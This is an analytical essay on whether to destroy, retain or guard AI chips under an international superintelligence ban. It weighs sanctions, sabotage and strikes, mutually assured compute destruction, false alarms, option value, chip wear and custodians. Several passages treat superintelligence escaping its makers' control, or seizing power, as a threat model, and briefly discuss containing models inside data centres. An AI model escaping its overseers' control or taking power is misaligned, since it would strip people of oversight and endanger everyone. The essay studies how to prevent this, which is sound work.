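### Sanctions, sabotage and force

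Even without AI chips of their own, governments can act against a defector. Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues would let a member take "Protective Actions" against anyone, inside or outside the agreement, when there is credible evidence of work towards superintelligence. The permitted measures include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips and military strikes on its hardware. Except in an emergency, members would first try trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that used force would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and under what conditions it would stop. It could not use the action to annex territory or change a government.

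The draft makes these attacks easier to start than an inspection. Inspectors can visit a suspected site within 24 hours of a request from the Executive Council, but the council acts only by consensus, so either of the two founding states, the United States and China, could block an inspection of its own sites. Protective Actions need no vote, and the council reviews them only afterwards. If one founding state cheated, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services and armed forces.

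The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are mixed. Sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli weapon, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, but both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Sabotage and bombing delayed Iran's programme, but the attackers had to strike again. Against AI, such delays could still be enough if governments acted again whenever the defector rebuilt.

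Air strikes could destroy a seized data centre within the four months or so that its training run might take, while sanctions usually take years to hurt. Sanctions would work better on a country that had not yet collected its chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling the chip supply could restrain outsiders even without universal membership. Members could refuse to sell them chips and machines, ban imports of their AI services, arrest researchers who went to work for them, and let their existing hardware wear out. The team adds that a rogue state would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage in chips with better algorithms. This argument is persuasive for most of the world, since few countries could build AI chips alone, but much weaker for the United States or China, which already have millions of them.

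Using force against a nuclear power is also dangerous. Under the draft, members are asked not to treat Protective Actions as acts of aggression, but a government that had just broken the ban would have no reason to honour that clause. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even human-level AI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear states. If he is right, a nuclear state without AI chips could still deter a better-equipped rival from attacking it. But the rival could also threaten nuclear retaliation against anyone who bombed its data centres. Nuclear deterrence also offers no protection against a superintelligence that escapes its makers' control, since the makers would not have chosen to attack.

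Smaller states have fewer options. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a state that cannot carry out sabotage or cyberattacks may see few other ways to ensure its survival against an opponent close to decisive superiority. Under a ban, such states would depend on a stronger member to act for them. If they doubted it would act, they would have more reason to want their own chips.

A government that greatly fears superintelligence can threaten force more believably than it can threaten a restart, unless it fears nuclear war even more. The more it fears a rival's project, the more it gains from destroying that project and the less attractive a restart becomes. Under Gan's baseline values, waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6 if the rival's project has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and nothing if the chance is 80%. Stopping the project and returning to the pause would be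 worth 2.5, before subtracting any losses from the attack.

### The comparison with reserve warheads

The United States already keeps nuclear warheads in reserve in case arms control fails. After the Cold War it removed thousands of warheads from its missiles and bombers but stored some instead of dismantling them. The Pentagon's 1994 review of nuclear policy justified this as a hedge against the failure of reform in Russia. The reserve also lets the military replace a type of warhead that develops a fault. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 1,770 deployed warheads and 1,930 in reserve. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited each side's deployed warheads but not those in storage.

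Retained chips would be a hedge in the same sense. A state could put them back into use much sooner than it could build new ones, and a rival would have to take that into account. The warheads also show that two states can limit the weapons they have ready for use while both keep a large reserve, as Russia and the United States did for decades.

The comparison between retained chips and reserve warheads fails in three ways. First, reserve warheads supplement a deployed arsenal that already deters an attack, whereas under a ban no state would have a lawful superintelligence in service. Second, chips alone would not restore the balance, because their owner would still have to do the research and training, and the defector would already be ahead. Third, putting a stored warhead back on a missile adds to a threat that its owner hopes never to carry out, whereas restarting AI development is itself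 the dangerous act and could kill everyone, including the people who ordered it.

Warheads also last for decades with maintenance. A state that wanted its chip reserve to last as long would have to keep replacing the chips, so at least some chip factories would have to stay open.

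## Keeping chips where a rival can disable them

A government that guards its own reserve of chips can start using them again whenever it likes. To prevent this without destroying the chips, the parties could give each government the means to disable the other's reserve.

The most detailed version is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, where the world "intentionally enters a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". The deal slows AI development but lets the stock of chips grow, so it makes the new chips easy to destroy. If the deal collapsed, both countries would then return to roughly where they started.

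### Codes, and data centres next door to a rival

Kokotajlo described two methods to 80,000 Hours, and he would use both. Chipmakers could design new chips that work only while they receive codes from the rival country, so China could disable American chips by withholding its codes. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, while China built its own in Canada. In a crisis each country could send troops to seize the other's sites, and Kokotajlo expects that the staff would wreck the chips before giving them up. He hopes this would cause little bloodshed. A world war would be much more likely if China instead had to fire missiles at data centres in Northern Virginia, next to Washington.

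Kokotajlo gives examples of what might trigger the destruction of chips, but no fixed rule. A country might start using AI to improve AI at a runaway pace and ignore all protests, or stop letting others see what its data centres were doing. The deal might also break down over something unrelated, such as a war over Taiwan. He wants a government that orders destruction to lose a great deal by it, so that nobody threatens it over a tariff.

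Losing the new chips would cancel most of what a defector gained by waiting for the stock to grow. Forethought explains that each country also keeps in cold storage as many chips as it had before the deal, where the rival can't destroy them. The plan puts new chip factories and robots in special zones that the rival can attack, because a defector that kept them could quickly replace its data centres.

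Cold storage would make the effects of the destruction very unequal. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%, but the United States holds 80% of the stored chips and China only 8%. If both sides destroyed everything within reach, the American lead would grow from less than 2:1 to 10:1. China would have good reason to hesitate, and an American president might be less reluctant.

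When a ban began, about 36 million H100-equivalents would already be installed in the United States. At a kilowatt each, they need about 36 gigawatts, more than ten times what Mongolia's power stations can produce, so most of them would have to stay where they are. Building new sites abroad could also be expensive, mainly because of delays. In a financial model by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would, while differences in wages and land prices matter little. The United Arab Emirates drops to fourth place in the model if war in the Middle East delays construction there by a year and a half. Investors would worry about similar delays in a country that negotiators had picked because a rival's army could reach it.

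The host countries would have to agree too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a critic who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if they learn that Canada was chosen as a soft target. Mowshowitz doesn't think this would be especially hard if the money was good. If Canada refused, Kokotajlo would look for another country that was willing. He thinks some governments would welcome the sites because being able to destroy the chips themselves would give them influence.

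### Sabotage without a treaty

Mutually assured compute destruction resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed earlier in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that if a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals might start by secretly spoiling training runs, then bomb the data centres if that failed.

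Rival countries don't need a treaty to be able to disable each other's chips. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They want governments to make the likely steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities.

MIRI's draft is milder. It would give inspectors access to monitored sites within 12 hours and provide for remote deactivation. It would allow force only through the Protective Actions described earlier, which amount to a form of MAIM with legal backing.

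| | MAIM | Mutually assured compute destruction | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires a treaty | No | Yes | Yes |
| Location of the chips | Wherever their owners build | New chips in a third country near the rival | Monitored sites at home |
| Response to a breach | Sabotage, then strikes | Withhold codes, seize or destroy the sites | Inspect, deactivate, then Protective Actions |
| Loss to the state that responds | None, unless the target retaliates | Its own new chips | None, unless the target retaliates |

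A government would find it easier to order a small act of sabotage than to give up all its own new data centres. But a state that expects sabotage can bury its data centres, guard them or spread them out, though a treaty can forbid these defences.

### How fast a switch has to work

Twelve hours is fast enough for some sites but too slow for others. By the training formula used earlier, 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, which is four times the draft's upper limit but less than half a percent of a 10^27 FLOP run. Five million working together could perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, or two-fifths of the Grok 4 run. Inspectors can also do little if soldiers block them from entering.

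Remote codes involve a similar choice. If each code lasted a week, a seized site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would complete 6% of a 10^27 FLOP run before its chips stopped. Five million chips in one cluster could finish the run in two days, so their codes would have to expire within hours. But if codes expired that quickly, a cut cable or a cyberattack could switch off services that hospitals depend on.

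Manufacturers did not design today's chips to require a foreign government's code to run. Inspectors could put a remote switch on the power supply, but a state that controlled the building could rewire the supply to bypass the switch. So to disable existing chips, a rival would need some physical means of reaching the site.

A data centre is not hard to damage physically. In March 2021, an accidental fire at the French company OVHcloud's site in Strasbourg destroyed one building and part of another in a single night. Cutting the power lines to a large site would stop it at once, unless it had generators and fuel, but would leave the chips intact. To prevent a restart, an attacker would have to hit the halls that house the chips.

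### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson of Forethought compares *Plan A* to a city that halts a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures of dry wood to study the fire. If the deal fails, the extra chips will make the race to superintelligence much faster than it would have been without a deal.

Davidson starts from the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The table applies the same rule to an explosion that would have taken a year with the chips that existed when the deal began. The first two rows apply it to smaller stocks of chips, which Davidson doesn't do.

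| Chips compared with the start of the deal | Change in speed | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 times slower | 25 years |
| 10% | 5 times slower | 5 years |
| Same number | None | 1 year |
| 100 times as many (*Plan A* in 2033) | 25 times faster | 2 weeks |
| 10,000 times as many (*Plan A* in 2040) | About 600 times faster | 14 hours |

The number of possible defectors also grows as more companies and countries acquire enough chips. Under *Plan A*, companies must publish new algorithms, and governments then decide which ones are too dangerous to use. A defector could adopt all of the banned algorithms at once, and a government that feared this might break the deal first.

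How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race already is. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% under a deal that holds, 10% in a race today, and 60% in a faster race after a deal collapses. The deal then lowers the overall risk only if its chance of collapse is below 9%. If the risks from the two races are instead 90% and 95%, the deal lowers the overall risk as long as its chance of collapse is below 94%. These numbers are invented, but Davidson also argues that people who are already very pessimistic about the race lose little if it speeds up.

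Davidson leans towards stopping the growth in chips and letting software improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, governments could add chips later, but they would struggle to get rid of valuable data centres once they were built. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post prefers a similar plan. Kokotajlo calls Davidson's plan reasonable but objects that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Extra chips could also make it possible to use safer methods that need, say, ten times as much computation.

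Under a ban, states can stop both chip growth and software progress. With a cap on production, the stock of chips would stop growing on the day the ban took effect. But at the current growth rate of 2.6 times a year, delaying the ban by one year would nearly double the speed of any later intelligence explosion, by the same rule.

### Whether a government would give the order

The AI Futures Project answers the dry tinder objection by saying that the new chips would be destroyed before anyone could race with them. Davidson's main doubt, as mentioned earlier, is that a betrayed government might prefer to race. Fear of retaliation keeps nuclear states from attacking, but here it could protect a government that cheats, because China might not dare to respond if the United States defected.

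Destroying the chips might not improve China's position either. The United States would already be ahead, and it could copy its models and research out of the data centres before the chips were destroyed. Companies would lobby hard against an order to destroy them. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to lift export controls on its chips, when far less was at stake.

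How much a government would lose by having the chips destroyed depends on how much of the economy runs on AI. Suppose it considers a superintelligence takeover as bad as losing everything it values. If it would lose 2% of that value with the chips, it should order their destruction whenever doing so would lower the chance of a takeover by more than two percentage points. If it would lose half of that value with the chips, factories and robots, the order would have to lower the chance by more than 50 points. The economy in the *Plan A* scenario moves steadily towards the second case. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans still have jobs, because AI and robots do most of the work. Under a ban, a limited number of chips would run older models, so the government would lose less by destroying them, and its threat to do so would be easier to believe.

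Kokotajlo concedes that governments might hesitate. He imagines a new American president who favours AI, and companies that say they have found a safe path to superintelligence. Other governments are unconvinced but not frightened enough to wreck their own economies, so the United States goes ahead. He argues that other governments would hold back only if the danger looked fairly small, and that after several years of open research they could judge it better than governments can now. This argument is reasonable for a project that everyone can watch, but weaker if the project is secret, or if an intelligence explosion takes two weeks and governments spend the first week arguing. Kokotajlo also says his greatest worry about the plan is that regulators will approve something dangerous.

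The more chips there are, the faster governments must act and the more they lose by acting. With the stock frozen at today's size, an intelligence explosion that takes a year leaves time for a cabinet to meet, check the evidence and try sanctions before disabling any chips.

With more than two powers, each may also have to rely on a rival to act. Davidson asks where Europe would put its data centres if it caught up. If some were within China's reach and others within America's, the United States could not stop a European project alone. It would have to trust China to destroy the data centres within China's reach, and China might be working with Europe.

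### False alarms

Davidson suggests that governments could avoid hesitation by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible but also make mistakes more dangerous.

Suppose there is a 2% chance of a breach in any year, inspectors' instruments detect 95% of breaches, and there is a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year without a breach. Then about five alarms in six are false. An automatic system with that false-alarm rate would have an 88% chance of destroying the chips by mistake at least once in 20 years. Even with a 1% rate, the chance would be 18%.

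Nuclear warning systems have given false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the report was false. An automatic system might have launched in response, so although human hesitation weakens deterrence, it can also prevent a disaster.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that warning signs are even less clear for AI than for missiles. Radar can detect a launch, but whether an advance in AI is dangerous may be a matter of opinion among experts, who often disagree. In one episode of *Plan A*, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents settle the matter by bargaining and threats. The essay argues that countries would be unlikely to agree to hold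 each other's economies hostage without rules for resolving such disputes. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the team would gladly adopt a better structure, and that openness and the threat of destruction together would still improve on the present situation.

A ban has a clearer trigger, because any training run above 10^24 FLOP would violate MIRI's draft, whatever its purpose. Governments would still have to agree on whether such a run had taken place, but not on whether a new method was dangerous. A state that wanted to delay them could dispute the evidence of the run.

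### First strikes and other motives

Friedman warns in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that deliberately exposed data centres may tempt states to strike first. Nuclear states keep some weapons in submarines so that they can retaliate after any attack. Data centres placed within a rival's reach are easy targets, so in a crisis their owner may feel that it must use them before they are destroyed.

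Remote codes reduce this danger. If China bombed the American data centres, the United States could still stop sending codes to China's chips, because it doesn't need a data centre in Mongolia to do that. As long as the locks work, a first strike can't save the attacker's own chips. The danger returns if one side secretly learns to defeat the locks. Davidson describes a defector that disables the locks, disrupts the enemy's armed forces and flies in troops to defend its sites. To prevent this, he would keep each country's military away from its own data centres and out of the host region.

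A state might also destroy the chips for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. A comment in *Is it Actually a Deal?* suggests that China could trigger the destruction because its economy depends less on AI chips than America's does. Governments might also fear an unstable leader on the other side. Zvi reports that Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, prefers a button that hurts everyone to one that lets a government cut off its enemies and exempt itself. The button that hurts everyone has less of an advantage if one side depends less on its chips or has more in storage.

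### What could leave before the strike

A state preparing to break the agreement might first move its chips out of reach. Servers containing 100,000 H100s weigh about 1,600 tonnes, which an American C-17 transport aircraft could carry in 21 flights. The new site would need 100 megawatts of power, and technicians would have to reconnect everything. Inspectors would probably notice the broken seals and the military aircraft. If the chips were in Mongolia, which borders only China and Russia, the aircraft would also have to cross one of those countries. The move would therefore give a rival some warning, though perhaps not enough if it needed weeks to decide.

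A trained model is much easier to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards who search people for drives. Those measures would help contain an AI or catch a thief. But a government that wanted a copy could order its own guards to let it through, so foreign inspectors would need to watch the doors as well.

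If the strike comes before the training run ends, the defector loses most of the work unless it has saved copies along the way. After that, the defector may already be running the finished model elsewhere on a small number of chips. No code or air strike would reach chips that inspectors had never found, such as the 1.5% that *Plan A* expects to remain hidden.

### Destroying chips now or in a crisis

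Destruction on demand lets hospitals, companies and researchers keep using the chips. To stop a defector, though, governments have to detect the breach, decide to act, destroy the chips, and do so before the model leaves them. If each step has a 90% chance of success, all four succeed 66% of the time. For an overall chance of 90%, each step would need a chance of more than 97%.

A 66% chance of losing the chips might still deter a cheat. Under Gan's baseline payoffs, a 32% chance that the rival races in response in time is enough to deter cheating, and losing the chips would probably be at least as bad for the cheat as such a race. But deterrence fails against a leader who doubts that the rival will act or who believes the prize is worth the gamble, and that leader would keep the chips about one time in three.

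If the parties shred the chips in advance, nobody has to decide during a crisis whether to destroy them, and their owner can't move them, defend them or talk a rival out of destroying them. But the parties also lose the chips' present uses, even if nobody would ever have cheated and there would never have been a false alarm.

The parties could also destroy most of the chips now and keep the rest where a rival can disable them. If they kept a tenth, less of the economy would depend on the chips, and a government would find it easier to order them destroyed. If it still didn't give the order, an intelligence explosion would, by the AI Futures Project's rule, take about five times as long as with today's stock.

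## Keeping a lawful reversal possible

The parties to a ban might agree to end it because researchers had found a safe way to build superintelligence or because the danger had turned out to be smaller than they feared. They could resume development within weeks or months if they had kept their chips in working order, but would probably have to wait a decade or more if they had dismantled the chips and the supply chain.

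### The value of waiting

Economists have studied the value of keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a piece of wilderness that its owners could develop now or later, but couldn't restore once they had built on it. If the owners expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an extra value that comparing average costs and benefits leaves out. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

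This extra value is called quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) relates it to later work by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck on business investment. A firm that can't get its money back after building a factory may do better to wait, even if the factory already looks profitable.

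Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that superintelligence will still look too dangerous in ten years, and a 40% chance that researchers will have made it safe. Compared with keeping the chips for good, destroying them gains 10 points in the first case and loses 12 in the second. If the government has to decide now, it should destroy them, because 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. If it can wait ten years and then destroy them only in the first case, it can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. The difference of 4.8 points is the quasi-option value. Waiting is better as long as the added danger during those ten years lowers the expected value by less than that.

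The argument for keeping the chips depends on uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a real prospect of learning more. Destroying chips is only partly irreversible, since a determined state could rebuild the industry. Human extinction is completely irreversible, so the same reasoning supports the ban itself more strongly than it supports keeping the chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, applies a similar idea when it recommends that governments build an "Off Switch", the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities, before they have agreed to halt anything.

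Learning more is also uncertain, and the agenda warns that the research needed to resume safely could take decades. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade would probably not be enough if only humans worked on alignment. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could solve the problem in a few years, but a strict ban would forbid building them. When a reader of *Plan A* suggested using the extra time to raise human intelligence across the whole population, a member of the AI Futures Project replied that this would be very unlikely even within 60 years. If the research does take decades, few of today's chips will still work by the time it is done.

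### Why the option is also a temptation

Option value depends on the holder using the option well. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study people who can't rely on themselves to do so, using saving as the example. People want more choices if they expect to learn more about their own needs, and fewer if they expect to be tempted. They find that the best rule always includes a minimum level of savings.

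A ban could use a similar rule. A government could run fewer chips than the treaty allowed, or destroy more of them, but it could not use chips for forbidden training without the other parties' consent. The rule would work only if someone could enforce it against a government that had changed its mind, which is the problem of time inconsistency described earlier.

Companies that kept working chips but could use them only to run ageing models would also have good reason to lobby for looser limits every year, since the American stock cost more than a trillion dollars by the earlier estimates. A lawful restart would use the same buildings, chips and engineers as a breach. Inspectors who saw a large training run begin could tell whether it was lawful only by checking whether the parties had approved it, so the treaty has to specify who can approve a restart and on what grounds.

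### When the parties could lift the ban

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions, though they leave the details open:

- Alignment researchers have a record, built up over years, of solving the problems they take on.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A cautious development project is in place, and the whole world can monitor it.

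Governments might also want solutions to unemployment, concentrated power and international instability first.

None of these conditions has a measurable test. Negotiators could count warheads under START, but here they would have to argue about whether experts agreed and whether a record was long enough. The first condition may be especially hard to meet because some alignment problems may appear only in models more capable than the ban allows anyone to train. Evidence from weaker models might then never convince the sceptics.

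The draft has no end date. Its Executive Council would hold a review conference every three years and could amend the agreement only by consensus, so the United States or China alone could keep the ban in force. Scher and colleagues intend this to protect the training limits from short-term pressure. The earlier version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website is stricter about changes to the main text. A third of the members would have to support considering an amendment, and any one member could vote it down, so even a small state could block the return of superintelligence research for everyone.

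Under both versions, a state that withdrew on its own would have to hand over its large clusters and chip-making machines, or make them permanently inoperable, before its notice period ended. Keeping them past that point would be a breach, so retained chips can lawfully be used for a reversal only if the parties decide on it together.

### Temporary bans, permanent bans and Plan S

If the parties expect to lift the ban, keeping the chips could save them years of rebuilding. If they intend the ban to be permanent, only the chips' present uses and any help they give against a defector could justify the risk of keeping them. MIRI's draft has unlimited duration, but it is a temporary ban in the sense that the parties expect to lift it.

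Plan S (the S stands for "shutdown") is a sketch published alongside *Plan A*. In it, the United States and China stop advanced AI development around the world by about 2030 and place auditors in each other's projects. Existing data centres stay open and run existing models. Governments track the chips and log their use to make sure nobody is training a large model, and they ban research into better algorithms. The halt is meant to be long, but the sketch does not specify what should follow it.

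A member of the AI Futures Project called Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than *Plan A*, but said that the sketch was less detailed and ended ambiguously. The project prefers *Plan A* mainly because it expects a full shutdown to break down at some point. Zvi explains the view that an agreement lasts longer if development continues and people receive some of the gains. But one member of the project put the chance that the deal in *Plan A* would collapse or seriously weaken by 2040 at around 50%. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he might switch to something like Plan S if it proved more feasible and more stable.

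If the project is right that a shutdown would not last, Plan S would leave the chips available for a race when the agreement fails. That is a reason to combine a halt with destroying the chips, as the reader quoted earlier proposed.

### A simple comparison

The main considerations fit into one formula. The parties should keep the chips if:

u + p × d × v > q × D

The values below are invented and cover a period of 20 years.

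| Input | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| u | Value of the chips' present uses | $10 trillion |
| p | Chance that the parties lawfully lift the ban | 20% |
| d | Years of rebuilding saved | 10 |
| v | Value of resuming a year earlier | $5 trillion |
| q | Added chance of a wrongful breakout if the chips are kept | 1% |
| D | Expected loss from a breakout | $1,200 trillion |

The last figure is based on two assumptions: that a breakout has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that human survival is worth a century of world output, or about $12,000 trillion. Many people would reject putting any price on human survival. A higher price would strengthen the case for destroying the chips.

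With these values, keeping the chips is worth 10 + 0.2 × 10 × 5 = $20 trillion and the added risk costs 0.01 × 1,200 = $12 trillion, so the parties should keep them. If the ban is permanent, p is zero and the benefit falls to $10 trillion, so they should destroy the chips. They should also destroy them if q is 2% instead of 1%, because the risk then costs $24 trillion.

Destruction becomes the better choice once q exceeds the benefit divided by D.

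| Chance that a breakout kills everyone | Highest acceptable q, temporary ban | Highest acceptable q, permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 0.83% |
| 95% | 0.18% | 0.09% |

Making the ban permanent halves the acceptable risk. Raising the estimated danger of a breakout from 1% to 95% divides the acceptable risk by 95. Two governments that disagree only about how deadly superintelligence would be can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the chips. A government in the bottom row would need to be almost certain that nobody could seize or misuse the chips.

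On the other side, only v, the value of resuming a year earlier, could matter as much. If v equaled an extra year of world output, about $120 trillion, the benefit of keeping the chips would rise to $250 trillion, and the highest acceptable q in the bottom row would be 2.2% under a temporary ban. But a government that thinks a breakout is 95% likely to kill everyone would probably also expect a safe restart to take much longer than 20 years, which lowers p.

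The inputs also affect each other. If the parties leave the chip factories running, d might be one year instead of ten, and keeping the chips would be worth only $11 trillion. But a defector could replace destroyed chips just as quickly, so destruction would prevent fewer breakouts. If q fell to 0.2%, the risk would cost $2.4 trillion and the parties should still keep the chips. Keeping the chips would also lower q if it deterred a secret project.

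Negotiators can reduce q through inspections, physical locks and a careful choice of custodian, but they can't do much about D or v. If Plan S had the same 50% chance of collapse as *Plan A*, and one collapse in ten led to a breakout that destruction would have prevented, q would be 5%, which is too high for every row of the table except the first.

### How long the option would last

The formula treats the years saved as fixed, but chips wear out. Meta's Llama 3 training run had faults at a rate equivalent to about 9% of its chips a year. Some of those chips worked again after a restart, so the permanent losses were probably lower.

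The evidence from longer use is mixed. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Titan supercomputer used 18,688 Nvidia processors for more than six years, but engineers had to rework the processors' mechanical assemblies twice and their circuit boards once. Failures depended heavily on how well the cooling system removed heat. In 2025 the Google executive Amin Vahdat said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still fully used.

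Companies usually retire chips because better ones become available, and a ban would largely remove that reason. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed useful life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half.

Switched-off chips should last longer, because heat and electric current cause much of the wear. Defence suppliers keep unpowered semiconductors in dry, sealed packs for a decade or more. But Nvidia released the H100 only in 2022, so nobody has stored one for that long. A server also contains many parts that age differently. Seals dry out, some capacitors deteriorate without power, and solid-state drives slowly lose their data. The industry standard requires a heavily worn data-centre drive to hold its data for only three months when switched off. Custodians would need to keep copies of the software elsewhere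 and test a sample of the servers regularly.

Spare parts could run out before the chips wear out. In 2002 *The New York Times* reported that NASA was searching eBay for Intel 8086 processors, a design from 1978, to keep the space shuttle's test equipment running. Operators of an AI reserve could take parts from some servers to repair others, if the inspectors allowed it.

If a constant share of the chips fails for good each year, the stock left after t years is the original stock × (1 − annual losses)^t. The table starts with 50 million H100-equivalents and assumes no new production.

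| Permanent losses per year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (a guess for sealed storage) | 48 million | 45 million | 41 million |
| 5% | 39 million | 30 million | 18 million |
| 9% (Meta's fault rate) | 31 million | 19 million | 8 million |

Even in the worst case, after 20 years the world would have more than a third of the computing power it had at the end of 2025. That would be enough to restart development without waiting for new factories, provided engineers still knew how to run the machines. If the parties ran half the chips and stored the rest, at losses of 9% and 1% respectively, about 24 million H100-equivalents would remain after 20 years. Running a chip now therefore reduces its value as a reserve.

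Limited production could keep the stock of chips constant. If 5% were lost each year, factories would have to make 2.5 million H100-equivalents annually to replace them, about a twelfth of what the industry now makes. But a state that broke the ban could also use those factories.

One commenter on Plan S would instead let the chips wear out. Governments would stop making advanced lithography machines, shut down the existing ones and buy back chips to speed up the decline. Without buy-backs, halving the stock would take about seven years at losses of 9% a year, 14 years at 5% and 69 years at 1%. This would be politically easier than shredding all the chips at once, but most of the danger would remain during the first years.

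Better algorithms could also more than make up for the chips that wear out. Even with the slowed progress assumed earlier, a 16-fold gain in ten years, a stock that had shrunk to 39% could do about six times as much as the full stock could at the start. This would make the remaining chips more useful for a lawful restart but also more dangerous if someone breached the ban.

### The last smallpox virus

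Governments have faced a similar choice with the smallpox virus, and have argued for decades over whether to destroy the last stocks or keep them for research. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. Its last known victim was Janet Parker, a medical photographer who caught it in 1978 at the University of Birmingham, where a laboratory was studying the virus. In 1980 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared the disease eradicated. Laboratories destroyed their samples or gave them up, and by the mid-1980s only two declared stocks were left. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta, and the other is at the Vector institute in Siberia, where Russia moved it from Moscow in 1994.

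WHO planned to destroy both, but the date kept moving.

| Planned destruction | What happened |
|---|---|
| End of 1993 | WHO postponed it while scientists debated the need for more research |
| June 1995 | WHO's Executive Board did not agree to go ahead |
| June 1999 | The Assembly allowed the stocks to remain until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | The Assembly extended the research without setting a new date |

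The Assembly returned to the question in 2007, 2011 and 2014, and again set no date.

The United States and Russia argued that researchers needed live virus to develop drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests in case smallpox returned. Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication campaign, wanted the stocks destroyed, as did many countries that held none. By 2013, most of WHO's advisory committee thought that live virus was still needed for antiviral drugs, but no longer for vaccines or diagnostic tests. American regulators approved one antiviral drug, tecovirimat, in 2018, after scientists had tested it against live smallpox virus.

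Fear of hidden smallpox stocks was also a reason not to destroy the known ones. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had produced smallpox virus by the tonne for use in weapons. In 2014 workers found six forgotten vials of the virus in a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health. The virus in two of them could still grow after some 60 years.

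In 2018, a Canadian team led by David Evans reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered by mail for about $100,000. Scientists had already published the genetic sequence of smallpox in the 1990s, so a skilled group might now be able to make that virus too. This weakened the arguments both for destroying the two stocks of smallpox and for keeping them. Destroying them could no longer guarantee that the virus was gone, and researchers could probably recreate it if they ever needed it.

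A chip treaty that keeps its stock "for now" could face the same repeated delays. Under WHO's procedure, the virus survived whenever governments failed to agree. The treaty could reverse that default by requiring the custodians to destroy the reserve on a fixed date unless the parties voted to keep it.

Better algorithms could make it matter less whether AI chips are destroyed or kept, much as DNA synthesis did for the virus. At the historical rate of progress, work that takes 100,000 H100s today would take about 400 after five years. Shredding millions of chips would then do less to stop a defector, and keeping them would save less time in a lawful restart.

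## Who holds the retained chips

If the parties keep any chips, somebody has to guard them, and the guard is better placed than anyone else to misuse them. The guard need not be the owner. For example, a company could own a server that soldiers guard, foreign inspectors have sealed, and two governments must agree to switch on. Negotiators therefore have to decide separately who owns the chips, who controls the building, who must approve switching them on, and who can shut them down.

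### Five possible custodians

The times in the table are rough judgements for chips in working data centres. Sealed chips, or chips with parts missing, would take longer to put to use.

| Custodian | Who can switch the chips on | Who can veto | How fast someone could seize them | After a coup or change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private owners under inspection | The company | Inspectors and the home government | The company at once, until police arrive | New rulers can give the company orders |
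| Each state on its own soil | The state | Nobody on the spot | Hours | New rulers inherit the chips |
| The United States and China jointly | Both together | Either one | Hours, for whichever has the site on its soil | New rulers inherit one key and the local sites |
| An international agency | Its director, under the members' rules | Depends on the voting rule | Hours for the host state, much longer for the staff | Little changes, unless it happens in the host state |
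| A neutral third country | The parties, if the locks work | The parties and the host | Hours for the host | The host's new rulers could seize the chips |

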